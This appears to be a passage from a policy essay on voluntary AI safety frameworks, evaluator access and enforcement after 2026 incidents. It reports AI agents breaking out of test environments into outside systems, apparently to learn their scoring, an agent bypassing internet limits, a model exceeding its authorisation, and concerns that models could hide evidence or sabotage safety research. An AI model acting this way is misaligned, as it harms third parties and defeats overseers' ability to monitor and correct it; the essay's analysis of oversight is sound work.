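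Some frameworks also tie a company's standards to those of its rivals. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out an attack, so it may not apply if another company's model already could. Google DeepMind's framework allows it to consider how much risk its model adds to the risk from competitors' models. Stelling and colleagues warn that such clauses could weaken standards everywhere, because each developer can release a model slightly more dangerous than the last and call the increase small. That model then becomes the baseline for the next developer. The Frontier Model Forum responds that a fixed threshold could hold back careful companies while others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

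xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were studying them, and both weakened some promises. In February 2025, xAI's draft committed it to having outside experts test its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" give outside experts fuller versions of its publications. It also replaced a promise to notify law enforcement immediately with one that it "may" do so, and it removed its specific capability thresholds. Between the two versions it had released Grok 4, a model whose results on hacking tests exceeded the threshold in the draft. xAI also published no model card (the usual summary of a model's tests and limits) for Grok 4 at its release, although it had committed itself to sharing results.

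Google DeepMind set a threshold for models that could substantially speed up AI research, and gave doubling the 2020–2024 pace as an example. The next version of the policy kept the word "substantially" but dropped the number. It also replaced the names of three internal councils that reviewed the company's decisions with "appropriate governance function".

Two companies are a small sample, and a change in wording may not mean a change in practice. Some of the old thresholds may also have been badly chosen. But neither company published a clear reason for its changes, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies were fixing bad thresholds or weakening their commitments.

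Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had since expanded their frameworks, but described the new versions as having "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, noted that the new versions appeared as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. That timing suggests that at least some of the improvement came from law rather than the Seoul pledge.

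None of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 AI Safety Index scored above a C+. Anthropic received 2.66 points, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, according to eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The grades also cover documented harms and transparency, among other things, so they don't show whether the companies' frameworks have improved on SaferAI's scale. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, several weeks before the first of the summer's break-ins became public.

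### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's promise to pause has been revised more times than any other, and the company has explained most of the revisions. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, matched sets of safeguards to levels of capability. Anthropic would pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026).

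The promise influenced Anthropic while keeping it was fairly easy. In a post on the policy's results, Anthropic (2026) says the promise led staff to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The company introduced its stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, in May 2025, at what it calls reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version of Anthropic's policy. This is Anthropic's own assessment, but outsiders can see the filters and the rival policies.

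In a review of the first year, Anthropic (2026) reported small lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing these lapses, which outsiders would probably never have found. But Anthropic itself judged that they all posed minimal risk, and it then relaxed the deadline it had missed, lengthening the interval between rounds from three months to six because the shorter one had led to rushed tests.

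In May 2025, the same month it introduced its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the accompanying security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from someone bypassing its filters than from theft by an employee.

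Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended the company's general promise to pause. Anthropic now commits to delaying development and release in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. Such a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

1. Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
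2. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

In the terms of Han and colleagues' race model, Anthropic used to promise to play safe whatever its rivals did. It now promises this only when it is far ahead or can see that everyone else is playing safe. Neither condition is met in a close race if even one competitor is careless.

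Anthropic's main reason was that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. It argued that if careful companies paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

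Anthropic also found its thresholds much harder to apply than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but the tests did not prove that they were dangerous either. It supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Although Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, it was unsure that the models were dangerous, so it had a weak case for asking rivals and governments to do the same.

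A single company might also be unable to put the safeguards for later levels in place. RAND, an American research institute, judged it "currently not possible" to secure model weights against the most capable state attackers, and thought this would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic considered defining the later safeguards loosely enough to make compliance easy, but decided this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

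Critics answered that Anthropic had withdrawn the promise for the one situation where it mattered. A company loses little by pausing if it has a comfortable lead or if its rivals are all equally careful. Competition was also not new in 2026. Some critics recalled that Anthropic's staff had described the policy as a way to tie the company's hands. The Future of Life Institute advised the company to reverse part of the change.

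Defenders replied that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy. An earlier version also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors' were weaker, on the ground that it would then add little to the total risk. The company made the change openly and explained it at length before the promise came due. Stelling and colleagues compare this favourably with the unexplained revisions at xAI and Google DeepMind.

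The defenders are right that Anthropic broke no promise, but that is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on such promises. A compliance study would have given the company full marks both before it withdrew its promise to pause and after it adopted a weaker one. The critics also assess the original promise more accurately, because if a company will pause only when its rivals let it, its promise cannot help with the race that makes a promise necessary.

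Version 3.0 did give outsiders more information. Anthropic now publishes reports on the risks from its models every three to six months. Independent reviewers must comment publicly on any report that covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve any decision to go ahead with a risky model mainly because rivals' models are just as risky. Anthropic also publishes safety goals and grades itself against them, though it calls these public goals "rather than hard commitments".

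Anthropic then revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four times in less than five months. In April, it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. By version 3.4, in July, the policy stated that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in situations other than the two above. This is stronger than the "may consider" in other frameworks, but Anthropic could still meet the commitment by seriously considering a pause and then deciding against it.

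The July version also changed the definition of a highly capable model. Anthropic would no longer treat the threshold as crossed if AI tools made research dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been, but overall progress stayed constant because the work had become harder. It reasoned that there would be less reason to expect a sudden acceleration in that case. That view of the risk is defensible, but METR later found it plausible that the company's models from the same month had crossed an early warning threshold for speeding up AI research, so Anthropic may have been close to crossing its own threshold when it changed the definition.

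### The break-ins and pauses of 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that someone had broken into its systems. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably done it, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The agents were taking a test of their hacking skills in an environment OpenAI believed was isolated from the outside world. METR investigated independently and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test would score them. The attack had ended a week before OpenAI linked it to its agents.

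Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, some as far back as April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). It disclosed a fourth incident in September.

Both companies then stopped some of their work. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted external tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier kinds of training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

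The pauses were partial, and they ended when the companies thought their safeguards were ready. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, September 2026) reports that both companies had largely restarted the paused work and that neither had adopted a formal pause. Both had meanwhile endorsed a letter in which more than 1,300 AI company employees asked the US government to support international efforts to control the pace of automated AI development. Anthropic said the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down.

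On 20 September, a little over three weeks after OpenAI lifted the hold on its largest run, an agent in training got around the limits on its internet access. OpenAI ended the agent's training run. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that by 25 September the company had also paused other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. AP instead linked the pause to incidents in the summer, when agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI committed to resuming only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place.

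Three days later, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

Development did not stop for long at either company. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express. OpenAI's figures for research tasks that its agents completed without human help extend to October, so either it had lifted the September pause within weeks or less capable models had kept working. The White House Accord, which both companies signed four days after OpenAI's second pause became public, has no rule on when a developer must stop, and the deadlines its signatories accepted in December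 don't add one.

### Did guidance work?

On a favourable reading, the developers showed restraint. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped training after an incident, although no law obliged them to and they lost time in a close race. Anthropic went further than its own policy required, because it had promised to delay only in two situations, and both concern its competitors' position rather than what its own models have done. OpenAI also withheld a product that customers would have paid for. The simple racing argument, that competition always makes a developer press on, cannot explain these decisions as well as Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms slow down to protect their own profits.

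On a less favourable reading, the companies acted only after their models had broken into other people's computers, and then set the length and terms of the pauses themselves. At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, by contrast, a regulator ordered the shutdown and outside experts rejected the owner's first restart plan. OpenAI decided for itself that it was ready to restart in August and had another serious incident within a month.

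The first pause probably also set OpenAI back very little. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by about 9% in two weeks. Even a complete stop of that length would have erased only a small part of a lead, and OpenAI stopped only some of its training. Anthropic paused some of its own work at around the same time, so neither company lost much progress relative to the other. A six-month pause while rivals kept working would be a far harder test of a voluntary promise, and no frontier developer has yet faced one.

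It is also unclear how voluntary the restraint was. The Center for American Progress reports that the Trump administration had already used export controls to take two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, off the market for weeks, and had persuaded OpenAI to accept a controlled release of GPT-5.6. After the attack on Hugging Face, state attorneys general opened investigations into OpenAI, and some members of Congress demanded hearings. Such pressure gives a company strong reasons to stop before it is forced to. This fits the record of soft law in other fields, where guidance tended to succeed when a government seemed ready to act if companies ignored it.

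The break-ins were also unusually easy to respond to, because Hugging Face could detect the intrusion and tell the public. If a model had instead quietly sabotaged safety research at its own developer, no outside victim would have raised the alarm, and the developer might not have known it had a reason to pause.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence for the favourable reading, because OpenAI acted on test results before the model had reached the public. It is weaker evidence about harm before release, since OpenAI kept the model and could still use it internally. The decision also rested on OpenAI's own tests and judgement of what was good enough. Another developer with the same results could have released its model without breaking any promise, as most frameworks are worded.

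## The case for layered voluntary rules with outside monitoring

A developer that tests its own model may misread the results, or may understand them and release the model anyway. Defenders of voluntary rules mostly accept this, but answer that a company's policy is one of several safeguards. Industry standards can specify which tests to run, and outside evaluators can check the results. Reports of past incidents show where earlier tests went wrong, and journalists, researchers and customers can put pressure on a company that ignores a problem. Although each safeguard will miss some failures, few should get past all of them.

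Soft rules can also change faster than statutes. *Soft law 2.0* points out that any organisation can start or amend a programme, and a programme can cross borders where governments have not agreed on a treaty. The paper calls for each programme to include, from the start, a reason to comply and a way of checking compliance. Otherwise, it warns, the public may see the programme as a way of looking ethical without doing anything.

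A hasty law can do lasting damage. Wildeford cites the National Environmental Policy Act, an American law whose full environmental reviews have sometimes taken more than four or five years and delayed clean energy projects. Existing law also still applies while legislators learn which practices work. When a political consultant used a cloned voice of President Biden to discourage people from voting in New Hampshire, the Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million under a 1991 law on automated calls. But a fine after the event is a much better remedy for a fraudulent call than for an epidemic, and Wildeford concedes that containing the damage is a separate problem.

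In *Radical Optionality*, the legal scholars Winter and Bullock argue that government should avoid heavy AI regulation for now while building the ability to regulate later. They think AI could transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, perhaps within ten years, and that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, but that nobody yet knows how best to govern it. Strict rules now could block useful work or write the wrong definitions into law. Waiting to prepare is also dangerous, because a government needs years to hire experts and learn how the technology works.

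Winter and Bullock would supplement voluntary rules with binding ones, most of which concern information. They want developers to be required to report to the government, employees to be legally protected when they disclose a danger, and officials to be able to update legal definitions quickly. They also want the government to test models before release, under both voluntary and compulsory schemes. Companies' safety practices would stay largely voluntary. This position is stronger than a defence of pledges alone, because a company could not cut off the government's information by rewriting its own policy.

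### Persuasion first, punishment later

The best-known theory of how soft and hard measures can support each other is responsive regulation, which the law professor Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite set out in a 1992 book of that name. They picture a regulator's options as a pyramid, with persuasion, the most used, at the base. If a company doesn't respond, the regulator moves up to a warning, then a civil penalty, then prosecution, and finally suspension or revocation of the company's licence. If the company starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

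Ayres and Braithwaite reject punishment as a first response because it costs a lot and antagonises people who would have complied anyway. They also reject persuasion alone, because a company that cares only about profit will exploit it. In their theory, gentle treatment works at the bottom of the enforcement pyramid because there are severe penalties at the top.

An invented example shows why. Suppose a company can save $100 million by skipping a safety test, and outside evaluators notice half of such breaches. If the only consequence is bad publicity costing $40 million, the expected cost of the breach is $20 million, so skipping the test pays. If a regulator also imposes a $500 million penalty in half of the cases that evaluators notice, the expected cost rises by $125 million to $145 million, and the company does better to run the test. The regulator would then rarely need to impose the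 penalty and could spend most of its time giving advice.

Without the upper steps, persuasion still works on a company that wants the advice. A developer has its own reasons to fix a hole in its security, just as chemical companies did to prevent explosions. Persuasion is much weaker where compliance costs the company more than it gains, and the argument from competition is about those cases.

The United States has severe measures available, but they don't work like the top of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, because a developer cannot tell in advance which broken promise would trigger them or whether cooperating would spare it. The American government used export controls against two Anthropic models. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack on Hugging Face one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI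 pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A developer may even fear that disclosing an incident would only give evidence to a prosecutor.

Responsive regulation also needs time, since the regulator must see how a company responds before escalating. That works for late reports and badly designed tests, which happen often and do little harm individually, but not for a breach that could cause a catastrophe the first time. Braithwaite later described starting with persuasion as a strong presumption that a regulator may override in an emergency, but it can do so only if it already has the power to act.

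Ayres and Braithwaite also worried that a regulator might become too friendly with the industry it supervises. They proposed giving a public-interest group the same information as the regulator and the same right to sue companies. AI evaluators have gained some of that information but not the right to sue.

### How much four layers catch

Suppose a developer has four safeguards, and each misses 20% of dangerous failures. If the safeguards work independently, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16% of those failures, or one in 625, get past all four. The mathematical argument for layering is that four mediocre safeguards can together catch as many failures as one excellent safeguard.

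Now suppose there is also a 5% chance of a common-cause failure that defeats all four at once. The share that gets through is then:

5% + (95% × 0.16%) ≈ 5.15%

That is 32 times as many failures as before. The table gives the result for different numbers of safeguards.

| Number of safeguards | Failures that get through if independent | With a 5% chance of a common-cause failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 24% |
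| 2 | 4% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 5.15% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5.03% |

Adding safeguards beyond the third hardly helps, and neither does improving the existing ones. If each of the four missed only 10% of failures, 5.01% would still get through. Halving the chance of a common-cause failure instead would cut the share to about 2.7%.

Testing the safeguards one at a time would not reveal the problem. Each would appear to miss 24% of failures, and someone who multiplied the four miss rates would expect 0.33% of failures to get past all four safeguards, about a fifteenth of the true share.

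In the earlier example of six developers, highly capable models brought the yearly risk of catastrophe to 3%. Four independent safeguards that caught lapses in time would reduce it to about 0.005%. With the common-cause failure included, the risk would be about 0.15%, which is two and a half times the 0.06% risk from the same developers with weak models. Layers are worth having in either case, but their value depends mostly on how likely they are to fail together.

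The 5% figure is invented, and it is probably too low when one management appoints, pays and can overrule every layer. If executives overruled every warning in one dangerous case in five, as the White House Accord would allow, at least 20% of failures would get through, however good the warnings were. Executives are also most likely to overrule warnings when a delay would be most expensive, such as when a rival is about to launch.

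Safeguards can fail together even when the people running them act in good faith. An internal team and an outside evaluator may rely on the same records of what a model did. A model that altered those records could mislead both, as could one that recognised a test they both used. In October 2026, METR warned that AI systems could cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, and urged developers to protect their observation tools as critical security equipment.

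Public scrutiny is harder for a company to stop, though it can fade. Google promised in 2018, after protests by its employees, not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. But management can partly control pressure from staff. Google later dismissed employees who protested against a contract with Israel, and by February 2025 it had dropped the promise, as Wildeford recounts.

Hugging Face is the best recent example of an independent layer. It disclosed the July break-in on its own, and OpenAI had not appointed it as a monitor and couldn't have overruled it. A fifth evaluator working on the same terms as the first four would therefore add less than a legally protected whistleblower or an official with a right to inspect, even if the evaluator were more skilled.

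### Testing by METR and by governments

METR is among the most active outside testers of frontier models, but it needs the developers' permission. In work published in March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Another three-week test, at OpenAI, by a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, also found new vulnerabilities, and the findings were published in October. Layers are supposed to catch failures like these, which the companies' own engineers had missed.

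METR has gained more freedom to publish. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that companies in an earlier pilot had no right to approve the final report, though companies had sometimes had that right before. They could still redact or anonymize information about themselves. They could also withdraw without disclosure at any time before they approved the use of their private information. Readers therefore could not take a lack of bad news about a company as a good sign. METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot "to provide robust accountability".

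Investigators may also get too little time. After the attack on Hugging Face, three researchers examined what had happened inside OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had two days on site at first and six in the end. They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

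More money should ease the staff shortage. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, though the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations spent more than that in 2010 alone. Outside access can also create risks. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys, which worked only for public models, and later probed its computer systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but such incidents give developers a fair reason to insist on security.

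Government testing also depends on developers' consent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's cooperation with the American and British institutes as voluntary. The UK AI Security Institute is a research body within government rather than a regulator. It can publish results and warn ministers, but it cannot demand access to a model or stop a release.

Trump added a federal testing scheme on 2 June 2026 in an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He gave officials 60 days to write classified tests of how well AI models can attack computers and to design a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".

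A developer that joins can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Those partners may receive the model before the public does, though some summaries count the 30 days back from public release. The developer and the government choose the partners together to help protect critical infrastructure. In the same order, Trump also told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain such models where appropriate, and to set up a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and distributes repairs.

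One of the best arguments for monitoring without penalties is that a warning can reduce harm even if the developer changes nothing about the model. If officials learn that a new model is unusually good at breaking into hospital computers, they can help hospitals fix the flaws before attackers exploit them. This approach would work less well for biological weapons, because human bodies can't be patched like software. The order's tests also cover only cyber capabilities.

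The scheme is weak in other respects. The developer decides whether to take part, and "up to 30 days" sets no minimum. Officials must accept confidentiality and nondisclosure terms, and the order provides for sharing their assessments with developers and researchers but not for a public report. Trump stated that nothing in that part of the order authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Officials who found a serious danger could tell the developer and warn partners, but they couldn't use the scheme to block the release. A model used only inside the company might never be reviewed.

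The White House denied on social media that the scheme amounted to oversight of AI models, saying that such "government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation, according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) puts more emphasis on the fact that the NSA will have tests and a procedure for reviewing models before release, which a later law could make compulsory.

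Sheehan (2026), in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, makes a related case for direct contact between officials and developers. When China's internet regulators first met companies about their algorithms in 2022, they had only a crude understanding of the technology. After years of writing tests and reviewing results, they understood it much better, which made their enforcement more reasonable. But Chinese companies were required to register their models and pass tests before release, and some waited months for approval. China's experience therefore supports the claim that regulators learn from testing, but it is not evidence that they would learn enough if testing were voluntary.

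The American scheme also shows how commercial and political pressure can weaken even a voluntary rule. Sheehan reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days of testing instead of 30. Trump cancelled the signing hours before the ceremony because he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give embedded evaluators roughly the same access as employees. These evaluators can follow a model through its training and ask staff why they made a decision, so they may notice a problem months earlier than outside testers, who often see a nearly finished model shortly before release.

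Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the company they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, but it could still lose business by criticising the company.

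METR's position is more independent. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. It explained that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some information would help attackers or competitors, but evaluators could examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. It also wrote that evaluators should own no equity in the company they assess.

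Anthropic at first sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, as did OpenAI, because both feared for their trade secrets, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story published by NDTV. Anthropic now plans three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, study narrow questions and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. The highest tier, which only METR has used so far, adds employee-like access.

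OpenAI published its own principles for assessors on 22 September, including time for the company to fix problems before anyone publishes them, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports. A short delay is reasonable when publication would show attackers an open door. On 16 November the company named four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce set out its terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's at length. They compare with METR's terms at Anthropic as follows:

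| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six staff | Six staff for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts |
| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | OpenAI may withhold material for security, technical or commercial reasons | OpenAI decides on any request for more |
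| Limits on publication | Narrow redactions, which METR may question in public | Redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Redactions of non-public material, and no results about internal-only models |

Transluce states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends. Apollo's staff can talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts them, they must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

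These limits are serious because a worried employee may be the only person who knows what an evaluator should ask. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews help evaluators find their blind spots. She also objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to NPR's story on Head Topics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluation, that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

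Of the other two assessors, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI acknowledged this was less than METR had proposed. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, which may be useful but is hardly independent oversight.

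Mowshowitz welcomes the programme overall because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access. He is right on the published terms. However, the pledge had no deadline, and OpenAI and Transluce plan to arrange a broader assessment in early 2027. If that assessment involves access close to an employee's, the current pilots will look like preparation for meeting the pledge rather than a retreat from it.

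Neither company has announced that any evaluator can halt training or a release. OpenAI comes closest, because Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted report. Under terms that Delaware's attorney general announced in October 2025, the committee can halt the release of a model. An evaluator may therefore be able to bypass the executives when it raises a warning, although the committee is still part of OpenAI's own foundation.

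### What monitoring adds without a penalty

Outside monitoring helps most directly when a company has made an honest mistake. The engineers who built the monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI presumably wanted them to work, so a list of vulnerabilities was useful to them even without any threat. One reason OpenAI gives for using outside assessors is that they can keep a company from merely confirming what it already believes. Many failures in other industries began when competent people stopped questioning an assumption.

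A published review can embarrass a company that does not want the reviewer's advice. In its May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, for example, METR said the company's survey of how staff used its models was weak evidence because of the sample size and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. METR's criticism carried more authority because it had seen more than the public had. But METR had no power to make Anthropic redo the survey or delay a model.

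In the simple race model, embarrassment would rarely be enough. At the 60% risk, with a prize worth $10 trillion, reputational damage would have to cost a developer $1 trillion. The reassurance from monitoring could be enough without a penalty only at somewhat higher risks.

Fudenberg and Koh suggested embedded evaluators as a way for rivals to catch cheating quickly, but the terms OpenAI gave Transluce would not serve that purpose. If OpenAI secretly sped up work on an internal-only model, Transluce could not publish its findings about the model, so rivals would learn nothing from the arrangement. METR's access at Anthropic is better suited to catching cheating, because METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up is the kind of information rivals would need.

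The same information could also make the race worse. A developer that learns it is falling behind may cut corners to catch up, as some players did in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment. Monitoring supports a slowdown only if developers have already agreed to one and will respond to a breach in a way that makes cheating unprofitable. Otherwise, it may only show developers how fast their competitors are moving.

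Monitors also supply evidence to legislators, who do have power over companies. On 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. Legislators drafting a law on audits can learn from the pilots what auditors need to see and how companies obstruct them. Transluce will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, and will record its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. These records could be more useful to a legislator than Transluce's findings about any one model.

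An evaluator's written warning would make it harder for a developer to claim in court that it could not have foreseen the harm. It is unclear whether California's case against OpenAI relies on this kind of evidence. Lawsuits also give a company's lawyers a reason to restrict what evaluators see and write down, so a company may voluntarily allow less monitoring as it becomes more useful as evidence.

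A company that dislikes an evaluator's findings can end the arrangement or choose a gentler evaluator next time. Evaluators know this, and know they can achieve very little without access, so even an honest one may hesitate to describe a borderline result harshly. Publishing the terms of the arrangement reduces the problem, because outsiders can notice if a company replaces a critical evaluator with a friendly one.

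Weak monitoring might do more harm than none. A reader of Wildeford's article commented that people can't afford a false sense of safety about this technology, even briefly. Such a false sense of safety would cancel out the benefits of monitoring only if it delayed other action or made developers bolder. Nobody has shown that it has done either, and the new evaluators have been fairly open about their limits. The risk is greater with a scheme such as the federal one, where the public may know that officials have tested a model but not what they found.

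The hardest case is when an evaluator finds a danger before release and the company disputes it. Suppose that in January 2027 Transluce concludes that an internal-only OpenAI model is sabotaging safety research. Transluce can tell OpenAI's executives and then the Safety and Security Committee. If neither accepts the finding, OpenAI can keep using the model, and Transluce cannot publish the result without breaking its agreement.

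## What makes a rule enforced

When a company breaks an agreement with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), the committee can fine the company, ask a court to intervene or, after a serious breach, reopen a deal it had already approved. Transluce has none of these powers. Congress also set a test for which agreements CFIUS may accept. Connor Martin, the former CFIUS official, used that test to assess the White House Accord for the Council on Foreign Relations.

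### The test for investment agreements

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense § 4565* (2018), CFIUS must determine that an agreement resolves the national security concern, considering whether its terms are "reasonably calculated" to be effective, to allow compliance "in an appropriately verifiable way", and to enable effective monitoring and enforcement. This wording is slightly looser than Martin's summary of the test as effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable, so officials need good reason, rather than proof, to expect the terms to work.

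Effectiveness is a separate requirement because a company can comply with a rule that does nothing about the danger. One law firm's account, *Department of Justice Announces Increased Monitoring and Enforcement of National Security Agreements*, adds that officials consider the parties' motives and incentives when they judge whether an agreement will work. Martin finds the Accord weakest here because it doesn't change companies' commercial incentives. He argues that a company has a business reason to move money from capabilities to safety only if the money earns as much there, and Anthropic made an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025.

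CFIUS has to write a monitoring plan for each agreement, covering who will check compliance, how and how often, and what officials will do if the company doesn't cooperate. If the company hires an outside monitor, CFIUS must make sure the monitor owes the company no fiduciary duty (a legal duty of loyalty). The chief executive or a delegate certifies that the company's reports are accurate, and the federal law against false statements applies to those reports. Many companies must also appoint a security officer, whom CFIUS expects to be available to meet officials without anyone else from the company present. At OpenAI, by contrast, Apollo's staff can talk freely only with employees the company has approved.

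CFIUS can insist on such terms because the company wants its deal to go through. An American developer doesn't need approval to train a model, so officials have no similar chance to demand conditions.

### When a fine deters

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if the penalty it expects is larger than what it would gain from a breach. Let *G* be the gain, *F* the fine, and *p* the chance that the company ends up paying it. The fine deters when:

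*p* × *F* > *G*

Suppose a developer would gain $500 million by releasing a model without waiting for a required safety test. A $1 million fine cannot deter the developer even if detection is certain, because it would still be $499 million ahead after paying. A $1.8 billion fine deters it once the chance of having to pay exceeds about 28% (500/1,800).

| Fine | Chance of paying it needed to deter a $500 million breach |
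|---|---|
| $1 million | Impossible |
| $1 billion | Over 50% |
| $1.8 billion | Over 28% |
| $5 billion | Over 10% |

The chance of paying, *p*, is lower than the chance of detection because the regulator also has to prove its case. If it detects half of all breaches and wins half of those cases, *p* is 25%, which is too low for the $1.8 billion fine to deter a breach. Delay also weakens a fine. To a company that expects a 20% annual return on its money, $1.8 billion payable in five years is equivalent to about $720 million today, so *p* would have to exceed 69% for the fine to deter it.

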